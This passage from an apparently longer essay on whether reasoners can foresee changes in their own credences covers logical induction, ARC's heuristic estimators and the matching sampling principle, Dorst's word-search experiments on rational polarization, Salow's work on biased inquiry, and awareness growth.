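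The average difference does not have to settle, as one of the paper's examples shows. The example lists sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster makes the same claim, that a certain unpredictable digit of pi is even, so a credence of 0.5 is right for all of them. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to that point are true, and the statistician finds an average rise of at least 0.40. If the next cluster, of 10,000, is false, the average becomes a fall of at least 0.40. No one could have predicted either result without the answers. If a program can work out each answer before the reasoner has to judge the next claim in the selection, the average difference does converge to zero.

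The logical induction criterion also does not require one inductor to defer to another. When the axioms leave a sentence open, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, each inductor's credence in it settles strictly between 0 and 1, but different inductors can settle at different values. If one settles at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the first can learn that the second will stay near 0.6 and still have no reason to change its own credence. They disagree permanently, even though neither expects its own credence to drift. The theorems therefore support deferring to one's own later credences, but not to those of every reasoner that meets the same criterion.

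### Replies and later work

Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of these limits and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every hypothesis a computer could follow and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full, but practical statistics uses the same idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. On this view, logical induction is a standard for judging and designing practical methods, so its speed matters less.

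They can also reply that some of the limits would apply to any reasoner with such a broad subject. The argument about timetables depends on the reasoner having to deal with every sentence of arithmetic, and a better algorithm would not avoid it. That is a good defence of the missing rate for theorems in general, but it does not show that a reasoner with a narrower subject and simpler traders must also lack one. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method works equally well with a smaller class of traders, such as those limited to time proportional to n. The resulting reasoner would run faster but notice fewer patterns.

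Some of the looseness comes from choices made to keep the proofs clear. If the kth trader's weight contained a factor of 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 1/2ᵏ, the proof would still work, and the limit on the twentieth trader's $1 account would fall from $6.3 million to $2,520.

The strongest reply is that "Logical Induction" does not build the absence of drift into its criterion. It sets out to satisfy only two requirements, that a program can calculate the credences and that no efficient trader can exploit them. Calibration, coherence in the limit and self-trust all follow. This is some evidence that good reasoning in general avoids foreseeable drift, at least for a reasoner with unlimited time to learn.

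Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using such credences when two programs can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. One well-known design cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate too. A logical inductor could instead supply a credence before any proof is found. But the theorems are asymptotic, so they don't guarantee that this credence will be reliable when the programs meet only once and must decide by a deadline.

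*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. A reasoner who expects its later credence to be 0.20 too high fails this test, because it would want to subtract 0.20. The paper also says that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting what that self will do. Logical inductors do something similar with beliefs, since they trust later prices that they can't yet calculate.

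The same result is harder to get for actions. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the act one would have wanted to commit to in advance. If the agent chooses its whole plan at once, and only its outward behaviour affects outcomes, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But then it makes no later decisions that it would need to trust. If it decides what to do in each situation separately, the proof must also assume that it coordinates well with itself, which Demski and colleagues consider unjustified.

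They illustrate the problem with an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5. Its beliefs about itself are accurate and it foresees no drift in them, yet it would do better to change how it chooses.

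## Heuristic estimators: should an estimate be able to predict its own error?

A logical inductor relies on a track record, since traders whose bets succeed gain influence over its prices. Mathematicians often have no such record and estimate a quantity from an argument about the quantity itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ask how many primes lie between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N when N is one billion. These numbers have more than 400 million digits, and the prime number theorem implies that about one in a billion numbers of this size is prime. The range covers 1,000 billion whole numbers, so it should contain about 1,000 primes. We can be confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might take an infeasible amount of computation.

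A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that would reason like this about any mathematical quantity. It takes an expression Y and a set Π of arguments about Y, and outputs an estimate of Y based on those arguments, written G(Y | Π). Christiano and colleagues compare it to a proof checker, which checks a submitted proof but does not search for one. The estimates can be only as good as the arguments people supply.

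*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which introduced the idea, lists six properties that such a program should have. It should estimate a constant correctly, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. If it receives a proof that Y is not negative, its estimate of Y should not be negative, whatever other arguments it has received. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or rearranging relevant ones. It should treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no program with all six properties.

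None of this requires logical omniscience. The program must estimate "2" as 2, but it does not have to estimate "2 × 2" as 4 until it is given an argument that includes the multiplication.

### Twenty digits

Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a root, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so the initial estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5, or 90. Each argument then computes one digit, which replaces one of the 4.5s.

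| Roots computed | Sum of the digits found | 4.5 for each remaining digit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| √101 to √104 | 19 | 72 | 91 |
| √101 to √107 | 19 | 58.5 | 77.5 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The estimate ends 12 below where it began. The sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13, so a change of this size is no sign of drift.

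An argument can also narrow a digit down without settling it. Suppose it shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, so that the sixth digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8. These average 6.5, so the estimate of the sum rises to 92. Finishing the calculation would then move the estimate to 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 or 93.5, which also average 92.

The digits for √105, √106 and √107 are all 0. If zeros kept appearing in a long sequence, a logical inductor would learn to expect more of them, but a heuristic estimator would keep estimating 4.5 for each remaining digit until someone supplied an argument that explained the zeros. Christiano and colleagues call the inductor's reasoning inductive and the estimator's deductive. They also want the properties of a heuristic estimator to hold for every expression and every set of arguments, whereas the theorems about logical inductors hold only in the limit.

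### Two forms of the principle

Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They base this principle on the martingale property of Bayesian reasoners. They loosely describe that property as being unable to predict the direction of one's next update, but their formulas concern only averages.

They call the simpler formula iterated estimation:

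G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Here Π′ is any subset of the arguments Π. The inner G is the program's estimate of Y from all of Π. The outer G estimates that number using Π′ alone, and the result must equal the program's estimate of Y from Π′.

Let Π′ contain only the computation for √101, and let Π contain the computations for √101 and √102. The estimate of Y from Π′ is 90.5, so the program's estimate of its next estimate must also be 90.5, but the next estimate will be 90. The program could discover this by working through the second computation, which appears in the question, but that would use an argument outside Π′. Iterated estimation therefore treats an argument as new information until the program has taken it into account, even if the program already has the text. A reasoner who has read the number on the slip but not yet divided it by 7 is in the same position.

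Iterated estimation resembles the expectation form of reflection and has the same weakness. A faulty program that doubles every correction would move from 90 to 91 instead of 90.5 if the first digit is 5, and to 81 instead of 85.5 if it is 0. The overreactions cancel on average, so the program's expected next estimate is still 90, but its actual estimate will be too high after a high digit and too low after a low one.

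The second formula, error orthogonality, rules this out:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

X can be any expression, and Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. The first factor is the error left in the estimate of Y after the program has used all of Π. The second factor is an estimate of X from some of the same arguments. The formula requires that, given Π₂, the estimate of X does not help predict the error in the estimate of Y.

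For example, let X be the sixth digit of √101. Let Π and Π₁ both contain the computation of that digit, and let Π₂ be empty. Whatever the digit is, a sound program's remaining error comes only from the other nineteen digits and averages zero, so the estimate of the product is zero. For the program that doubles its corrections, the average error after computing a digit d is 4.5 − d. The estimate of the product is therefore −8.25, so this program fails.

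Because Π₁ must be part of Π, an error does not count as predictable if predicting it takes computation that the estimate did not use. For example, if the estimate of Y stayed at 90 because no one had supplied the digit of √101, a digit of 9 would suggest that 90 was too low, but the estimate would not be at fault. Limits on the bookie serve the same purpose for bettors.

### Satisfying the property by fiat

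Both formulas ask the program to estimate its own output, and Christiano and colleagues find two difficulties with this.

One is that a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation with a few extra lines of code. The program would check whether it was being asked to predict its estimate of Y given all its present arguments and perhaps some more. If so, it would return its present estimate of Y. The equation would then hold only because of this special case, and the program would estimate everything else as before.

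Suppose a program with this special case starts every unknown digit at 6 instead of 4.5. Its first estimate of the sum is 120. When asked what its estimate will be after all twenty computations, it returns 120 again. Over many such sums, its final estimates will average about 90. The program always predicts no change, even though anyone who has seen a few finished cases could predict a fall of about 30.

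If a martingale test compares a reasoner's present credence with its forecast of its later credence, the reasoner can pass by giving the same number twice. A person who has read that rational people do not expect to change their minds could do this as easily as a program. Such a test shows that the two answers agree, but not that the reasoner's credences stay the same on average when it does the thinking. Testing that requires comparing its actual credences before and after thinking, over many questions.

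Always forecasting no change works less well for a logical inductor, because it has to trade on its forecasts. It would lose money whenever a trader could find a pattern in how its beliefs actually change. Iterated estimation has no such penalty, because it never compares the forecasts with the actual changes.

Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from the way a program estimates everything else. They do not know whether the special case is compatible with the other requirements, such as respect for proofs. One could try to detect it by asking for an estimate of the output of a different program that does the same calculation as G, since the special case would not apply there. But iterated estimation covers only questions written in terms of G, so a program could fail this check and still satisfy the definition.

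The other difficulty is that iterated estimation does little to constrain estimates of simple quantities. Every equation that follows from it includes the code of G in the expression to be estimated. Someone designing a good estimator needs conditions that fix its answers to easy questions, such as what the digit sum is likely to be before any computation. Iterated estimation can hold whether the program's first estimate of that sum is 90 or 120.

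An estimator can have the older properties and still change its answers in response to uninformative arguments. Christiano and colleagues describe an example from Eric Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis, an algorithm that estimates how often a logic circuit outputs "yes" and that adds up estimates correctly and respects proofs.

### Zero average error over a set of problems

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average. Choose a probability distribution over problems, and let E stand for the average over it. Let f be an estimator of the answer Y, and let X be a predictor, meaning a number that we can calculate from the problem. Then f is accurate relative to X if:

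E[(Y − f) × X] = 0

If X is always 1, this condition means that the errors average zero. If X is f itself, it means that the errors are unrelated to the size of the estimates, in that multiplying every estimate by the same constant would not improve them. A statistician who averages over many slips of paper takes this view.

Suppose every problem has the form Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The estimator 3b ignores a. Its errors average zero and are unrelated to its estimates, so it passes both of those tests. But its error is 2a, so anyone who looks at a can predict it exactly. An estimator f is accurate relative to a quantity X when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce its average squared error.

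A program can't meet this standard by recognising questions about itself, because the equation contains the true answers. The standard also suggests how to combine arguments. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of several estimates that has the smallest average squared error, and this sum is accurate relative to each estimate, but the weights still have to be calculated.

Christiano and colleagues show how hard this can be with jointly normal variables, which are random quantities whose weighted sums all follow bell curves. The task is to find the expected product of several such variables, each with an average of zero. The answer depends only on their covariances, which measure how each pair varies together. For four variables, with C₁₂ for the covariance of the first and second, it is:

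C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

The sum has one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables give 654,729,075 terms, and the number soon becomes unmanageable. However, some very large groups of terms have enough structure for a program to add them quickly, and each of these partial sums can serve as an estimate of the whole sum.

When the covariances are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, the weights that regression gives two partial sums depend on how many terms they share. If each sum has 100 terms and they share none, regression adds the two sums. If they share 50, it gives each a weight of 2/3 so that the shared terms don't count too heavily. Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating the overlap is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No efficient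 method of doing that is known. Their proof turns a logical formula into two groups of terms. One represents every way of making the formula's variables true or false, the other represents the ways of satisfying its clauses, and the shared terms correspond exactly to the formula's solutions.

They also conjecture that no efficient method, linear or otherwise, can merge such estimates with perfect accuracy. A program can often approximate the overlap by picking random terms from one group and checking whether they belong to the other. But Christiano and colleagues' algorithm can take exponentially long if the two groups are almost identical.

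Zero average error is easy to achieve on these problems. Each partial sum has it, and so does an estimator that always answers 0, because positive and negative answers balance. The hardness result applies to making the error unpredictable from the arguments that the program has already used. A bounded reasoner may therefore easily avoid drift on average across many problems and still be unable to combine just two arguments so that neither helps predict its remaining error.

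### Negative estimates for positive matrices

The second problem concerns the permanent of a square matrix, or table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Computing permanents is also #P-hard.

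Christiano and colleagues consider three quick estimates. The row estimate multiplies the row totals together and scales the result, as if the choices in different rows were independent. The column estimate does the same with the columns. The matrix estimate uses only the total of all entries, so it ignores both restrictions on which entries can go together.

For matrices whose entries are drawn from a standard normal distribution, regression gives the matrix estimate a negative weight. For three-by-three matrices, the weights are about 0.87 each for the row and column estimates and −0.30 for the matrix estimate. A three-by-three matrix with 10 in one corner and 0.01 everywhere else has a permanent of about 0.002, and the row and column estimates both match this. The matrix estimate is 8.4, because it includes products that use the 10 more than once. Regression combines the three into an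 estimate of −2.5, although a matrix of positive numbers cannot have a negative permanent.

In its *Research update* on the paper, the Alignment Research Center, the AI safety organisation where most of the work was done, accepts that the first estimate can be poor. Its objection is that there seems to be no natural way to correct the estimate once someone points out that the entries are positive. A program could return one fixed number for every positive matrix and perhaps stay accurate overall, but it would ignore three useful estimates. A more natural rule is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This never gives a negative answer for a positive matrix, although the answer is far too small in the example above. It also fails the accuracy test, which concerns corrections added to an estimate, while this rule multiplies by them.

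Christiano and colleagues think the greatest limitation may be the arbitrary choice of distribution. In the bell-curve distribution, only one three-by-three matrix in 512 has all positive entries, so regression can do badly on positive matrices with little effect on its average performance. A different distribution would give different weights. They conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still believe in the principle but have no formal version that satisfies them.

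They also leave open what an estimator should do with arguments that are correct but selected to mislead, like the theorems a troll shows to a mathematician. For example, an argument might add up only the positive terms in a long sum. One proposal is to penalise arguments for each computation they contain, so that a search for good arguments favours short explanations over long selective calculations. However, an argument that someone had already chosen could still mislead the estimator.

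### Competing with random sampling

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. Given a suitable explanation of how a neural network or other program works, a deductive estimator should estimate the program's average output at least as accurately as random sampling that takes about the same time. The center wants estimators for neural networks mainly because a catastrophic output could be too rare to appear in any practical number of random tests.

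Deduction and sampling differ here as they do in the digit example. Suppose a program has 2ⁿ possible inputs and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but the program outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a deductive estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ because it has no argument that connects those hundred inputs to the rest.

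The first version of the principle had a loophole much like satisfaction by fiat, because the explanation could just state the average output. The Alignment Research Center closed it by requiring good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the program. The explanation can only be about as long as the program's parameters, so it can't list the answer to every question.

This standard limits predictable drift, though it does not require errors to be unpredictable. An average error cannot exceed the root-mean-square error, so if 10,000 samples would give a root-mean-square error of 0.01, an estimator that matches them can have an average error of at most 0.01 over the same distribution of problems. Someone who knew only the distribution could not foresee a larger average correction. The limit shrinks at a definite rate as the estimator does more computation, whereas the theorems about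 logical inductors give no such rate.

The Alignment Research Center has met the standard in some cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages and covariances of the network's internal values, along with higher-order measures of how they vary together. The paper proves that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a sufficiently small target error in less time than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100.

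The method breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve it. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes. Both the paper and the contest concern random networks, and trained ones are much harder. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but not at estimating the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

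The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still uses something like error orthogonality when it builds estimators. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, explains that many of these estimators combine terms that are "subjectively uncorrelated", meaning that a clever gambler with limited computing power would see no connection between them. If the terms turn out to be connected, ARC expects there to be an explanation that an estimator could use. This is still a conjecture, and the account says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using such structure.

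## The case that foreseeable change can be rational

Under the reflection and betting arguments, foreseeable drift is acceptable only when a reasoner thinks its later credences will need correcting. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that such drift can be rational even when the reasoner expects thinking to make it more accurate and would gladly let its later self decide for it.

People often seem able to foresee changes in their own beliefs. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He had no view on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which most students at Oxford accepted and most at Harvard rejected. Once he chose Oxford, he could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, although his choice was no evidence that the distinction was sound.

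### A search for a missing word

In Dorst's main example, someone tosses a fair coin and then shows a reasoner called Haley a string of letters with gaps, such as P?A?ET. An English word fits the string (here, "planet") if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. Haley knows this rule and has seven seconds to look for a word before stating her credence that one exists.

Haley can see the whole string and already knows the words, so she only has to search her memory. The search is a small computation, like dividing the number on a slip by 7.

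Suppose that when a word fits, she finds it half the time. If she finds one, her credence should be 1. If she fails and conditions on that, it should be 1/3, because a quarter of all searches miss a word that fits and three quarters find nothing. Her expected credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5, as conservation requires.

Dorst thinks this leaves out that a string can look promising even when no word comes to mind, and that a competent speaker's credence should respond to that look. But Haley can't always tell whether the string really looks promising or she is missing something obvious. In Dorst's model, a string is promising exactly when a word fits it. After a failed search, the rational credence is 2/3 if the string is promising and 1/3 if it is not, and Haley remains unsure which is rational. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it leaves a rational person unsure how confident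 to be.

| Outcome | Chance | Credence if she conditions on finding or failing | Credence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word fits and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| A word fits and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No word fits | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average credence | | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Average squared error | | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Before the search, Haley's credence is 0.5 and her squared error is certain to be 0.25. She expects the search to cut that error to 0.08 and to raise her credence to 0.58. This predictable drift occurs because her credence rises by 0.33 on average when a word fits but falls by only 0.17 when none does, since a failed search is hard to interpret.

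Haley should still accept the search, whatever bets she is offered. For example, a ticket might pay a dollar if a word fits. At 60 cents, she would refuse it if she hadn't searched. If she had, she would buy it in exactly the cases where a word fits, for an average gain of 20 cents. At 40 cents, she would buy it without searching and expect to gain 10 cents, but searching raises that to 30 cents. At 30 cents, she would buy it whether or not she searched. Dorst proves that, for any decision, she would not expect the search to make her choose worse.

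### Being unsure what the evidence supports

In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) traces the conflict with reflection to an assumption people rarely notice. Three engineers share the same complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois has a credence of 0.5 that it is safe and Hiedi has 0.9, because they disagree about whether the controls handle smoothly. Mil suspects the controls don't, but she respects Hiedi's expertise, so she settles on 0.7, unsure whether this is the right response to the evidence.

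Now suppose Mil learns that 0.7 was exactly what the evidence supported. Under the reflection principle, applied to rational credences, she should stay at 0.7. But she has also learned that Hiedi misread the evidence, and she had gone as high as 0.7 because of Hiedi's opinion. She should drop to 0.6, which shows that learning which credence is rational can give someone new evidence that makes a different credence rational.

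The mathematician Dov Samet proved in 1997 that the conflict is general. In any finite model where reflection holds for every claim, a rational person must either be certain how much their evidence supports each claim or be certain of something plainly false. Anyone who thinks that people can reasonably doubt their own reading of the evidence therefore needs a weaker principle than reflection.

A replacement for reflection can't be too weak, however. Dorst describes an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of twelve positions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 2, their evidence leaves 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, so they give a credence of 2/3 to its being at an odd number. If it points to 3, they give 2/3 to its being at an even number. Anyone who bet on these credences would lose every time, yet the replacement that the philosopher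 Adam Elga proposed in 2013 permits these credences.

Dorst's alternative is a family of principles called trust. For a single claim q, writing P₀ for the present credence and P₁ for the later rational one, they imply:

P₀(q | P₁(q) ≥ t) ≥ t

Trust requires that if Haley supposes her later credence in a claim should be at least t, she is now at least t confident in the claim on that supposition, and likewise for "at most". High credences must go with likely truths and low ones with unlikely truths, but they need not match exactly, as Reflection requires. The glance at the clock fails the trust test, because the credence in "odd" is high only when the hand is at an even number. Haley passes, since a word certainly fits if her later credence is at least 2/3, and none does if it is at most 1/3.

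Good's proof that free information never has negative expected value relied on the strong form of reflection. According to Dorst, earlier joint work showed that Good's conclusion requires only the strongest of the trust principles, which extends the rule above from single claims to estimates of any quantity. A reasoner trusts its later self in this sense exactly when it expects that self to decide at least as well as its current self, whatever the decision. This is equivalent to expecting the later self to be at least as accurate on every reasonable measure.

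If rational people are always certain what their evidence supports, trust and reflection are equivalent, and a reasoner who foresees drift in its beliefs must expect some decision to go worse. Without that certainty, the equivalence fails. The martingale property follows from valuing evidence combined with being certain what it supports.

Dorst adds that a reasoner who meets the standard can't fall to a Dutch book in which the bookie offers the same bets whatever the outcome of the search. This doesn't contradict the two-day betting argument, by which a bookie could make a sure 8 cents from Haley, whose credence is 0.50 and who expects it to become 0.58. That bookie must sell her ticket back at whatever her credence has become, so Dorst's result doesn't cover the case.

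The restriction has some justification. If the bookie always charged the rational price, Haley could infer from an offer at 33 cents that no word fits, and she would refuse it. But she may know her actual credence without knowing whether it is rational. If the bookie's price matches that credence, she learns nothing from the offer and loses the 8 cents.

### Whether the drift is necessary

After a failed search, Haley's credence that a word fits averages 0.44, although a word fits in only a third of these cases. If she subtracted 1/9 from her credence after every failure, she would have 5/9 when she had missed a word and 2/9 when there was none. Her average credence over all searches would return to exactly 0.5, and her average squared error would fall from 0.083 to 0.074.

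These corrected credences can be just as ambiguous as the originals, since Haley may be unsure after a failure whether 5/9 or 2/9 is the rational one. They also satisfy the trust principle, so ambiguity can allow drift without making it inevitable. Dorst proves that any ambiguous way of updating that some reasoner would value produces drift from some starting credences, though these need not be the reasoner's own. Haley's credence drifts because a promising look raises it above the 1/3 that failure alone would support, while an unpromising look doesn't lower it below 1/3.

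Dorst responds to the worry that a better update might exist by assuming, in a footnote, that the reasoner can only keep its present credences, switch to some other fixed set, or update as the model describes. That assumption is plausible for someone who has never met a puzzle like this one, but much less so for someone who has done several hundred and checked the answers, because the correction requires knowing only that the search failed and what one's credence now is. Haley's difficulty is that once her credence has reached 1/3, she thinks lowering it to 2/9 would make it less accurate. Goldstein's reasoner is in much the same position, because he expects that tomorrow his credence will be 0.20 too high and he will see no need to correct it.

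Small foreseeable shifts in credence might add up to a large one. Suppose Haley does a separate search for each of a thousand coins. At the start, she is about 50% confident that more than half will land heads. If her average credence in heads for each coin rises to 0.58, she will end up almost certain that more than half will land heads, and she can foresee this.

Such a sequence can't meet the standard that Haley's single search met. Dorst proves that if each set of credences values the next, the first must value the last. A reasoner who is 90% sure that it will become at least 90% confident of a claim must then be at least 81% confident already. To get the large drift, Dorst relaxes the standard so that each step only has to improve Haley's accuracy about how the searches and coins turned out. He also has her forget each string afterwards but keep the credence she formed from it. She then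 welcomes each step when she reaches it, although at the outset she would have refused the whole series.

The example is plausible, since forgetting is normal for a bounded reasoner. But it challenges the norm less seriously than the single search does, because defenders of reflection already exempt people who expect to forget, and this sequence ends in near-certainty about a claim that is true only about half the time.

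### An experiment with word searches and marbles

Dorst tested the idea on 250 English speakers recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person did four tasks, each with a new coin toss. For one group, a word fitted the string if the coin landed heads, and for another group, if it landed tails. Everyone in these two groups saw two strings that a word fitted and two that no word fitted.

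Two further groups saw a marble drawn from an urn instead. If the coin landed one way, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour. Otherwise it held no black marble. Drawing a black marble settles the question. Any other marble is weak evidence, but its strength is clear, and the credence that the urn holds a black marble should fall to 1/3. These groups were included to check whether any drift came from ambiguity and not just from people underreacting to weak evidence.

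In the word-search groups, the average credence in heads was 57.7% for people whose words went with heads and 36.3% for people whose words went with tails. The gap was about 1.6 standard deviations when Dorst averaged each person's answers and 0.7 when he compared single answers. In the urn groups, the averages were 54.6% and 48.1%, a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations between single answers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the word-search gap and the urn gap was 7 to 23 percentage points.

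So people's credences drifted, and drifted more when the evidence was harder to read. The support for Dorst's explanation is weaker. His model implies that people who find no word should still be more confident when one fits. People who said they had found nothing averaged 42% confidence when a word fitted and 39% when none did, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people who claimed to have found a word were far from certain of it, so Dorst tried counting people as having found one only if they reported 100% confidence. Everyone else then averaged 52% and 45%. That difference is statistically significant, but he chose this definition after collecting the data.

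The accuracy figures raise a bigger problem. Dorst calculates that the average squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.17, but he uses each group's average credence, which hides the scatter of individual answers. Their standard deviation was about 30 percentage points. Including that scatter brings the error back to about 0.25, which is what people would have scored by staying at 50%. Dorst could reply that actual credences are noisy versions of the rational ones, and that only the rational ones need to become more accurate. Even so, the participants' drift didn't make them more accurate by this measure, so it isn't the kind he set out to defend.

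Dorst also concedes that the experiment establishes only that he could predict the drift. It didn't ask whether the participants could.

### Choosing what to think about

A reasoner that can foresee how a search will tend to shift its beliefs can choose searches that shift them the way it wants. Suppose Haley badly wants to believe that her colleagues like her, and has credence 0.5 that they do. She asks a friend who knows the truth to show her a string that a word fits if they like her, and a string that no word fits if they don't. Her expected credence that they like her, after she searches for a word, is 0.58. If the friend swapped the two kinds of string, her expected credence would be 0.42.

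Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, thinks that nobody can knowingly steer their own evidence toward a particular conclusion. In his example, a friend paints a white wall red if you are popular and shines a red light on it if you are not. Some philosophers hold that seeing a red wall in good conditions is conclusive evidence that it is red, while a person fooled by the lighting gets no evidence either way. If so, looking at the wall makes you certain that you are popular if you are, and leaves your credence unchanged if you are not. From a starting credence of 0.5, your expected credence would rise to 0.75. Salow finds this absurd, which seems right.

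His explanation is that knowing about a scheme changes what its results mean. Jurors expect the prosecution's case to be damaging, so hearing that side alone should make them more confident of guilt only if the case is stronger than they expected. Someone who asks a friend to speak up only with good news will learn from silence that the news is bad.

Salow then proves that, under some idealising assumptions, people can bias their own inquiries only if they can be unsure what their evidence is, and that any such uncertainty would let someone do so. He concludes that people must always be able to tell from their evidence what that evidence is. Dorst agrees that drift and this kind of uncertainty go together, but he allows both.

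The trust principle at least rules out the worst schemes. Salow describes another in which the friend sets an unmarked minute hand to 53 if you are popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. You can read the hand only to within a minute. If you are popular, you can't rule out any of the three settings, so you learn nothing. If you are unpopular, you can rule out either 52 or 54, and your credence that you are popular rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The trust principle forbids this scheme because your credence rises only when you are unpopular. It also forbids any scheme that is certain to raise a credence. If Haley knew that she would end at 0.6 or higher, her credence would already have to be at least 0.6.

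The wall and the word search both pass the test, so people can still steer their own beliefs to some extent. Dorst thinks they do this all the time, for respectable reasons. Looking for a flaw in a study is also a search, and finding one is easier to interpret than finding none. In one of his models, someone who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study that supports this claim, and expects to end at 24.2%. People are better at spotting flaws in evidence against their own views, so someone who wants to be accurate will often do best to examine the opposing study. In his simulations, two groups that both started at 50% and chose studies this way ended up far apart. Dorst admits that a person choosing a policy for life would expect to do better by examining both sides equally.

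Salow's argument is weaker against thinking than against observation. He leaves open whether someone could bias an inquiry carried out entirely from an armchair, and his proof assumes logical omniscience, which a bounded reasoner lacks. Haley's search of her memory is clearly armchair inquiry, so the proof doesn't cover it.

If Haley knows that she finds half of the words that exist, she knows that failing to find one should leave her credence at 1/3 on average. A scheme that relies on her staying at 0.44 works only while she ignores this. Dorst's defence is therefore most convincing for a reasoner with no record of how its searches turn out, and becomes less convincing as that record grows.

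### Possibilities nobody had considered

Thinking can also reveal possibilities that the reasoner had never considered, such as the argument from colours that settled the puzzle about dominoes on a chessboard. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call this awareness growth. They count a person as unaware of any possibility that would take further evidence or reflection to bring to mind, which means that much of ordinary reasoning involves awareness growth.

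In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a close friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may have been planning a surprise birthday party. This suggestion adds no new evidence about the evening, but it makes an affair seem less likely, even compared with the possibility that the two are simply good friends.

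Steele and Stefánsson use such cases to argue against Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that becoming aware of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Without a rule like this, a reasoner can't work out beforehand how an idea it hasn't had would change its credences.

Average drift is still unacceptable. As Steele and Stefánsson observe, people learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something. Imagine a detective who is 90% confident that a suspect is guilty. In similar cases, the detective has spent another evening thinking and, half the time, found an overlooked explanation and dropped to 60%. The other half of the time, the detective has stayed at 90%. The detective's expected confidence tomorrow is therefore 75%, and there is no good reason to remain at 90% tonight. Moving to 75% now would set aside some probability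 for explanations that haven't yet come to mind. A detective with no such record can't predict this average, and so foresees no drift.

Awareness growth therefore makes the later credence hard to foresee, but it does not justify ignoring any average the reasoner does foresee. The expectation form of reflection still applies, as it did to the chessboard puzzle.

### Credences held partway through

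The philosopher Julia Staffel defends a different kind of exception. She distinguishes transitional attitudes, which people hold while still working on a question, from terminal attitudes, the conclusions they reach. She argues that different norms apply to the two, so a foreseeable change that would be a fault in a terminal attitude might be harmless in a transitional one.

The sum of twenty digits from the previous section shows how this could work. After four square roots, the digits found so far added up to 19, and the estimate of the full sum was 91. Anyone could foresee that the 19 would grow, but that isn't a fault, because 19 was a running total, not an estimate of the full sum.

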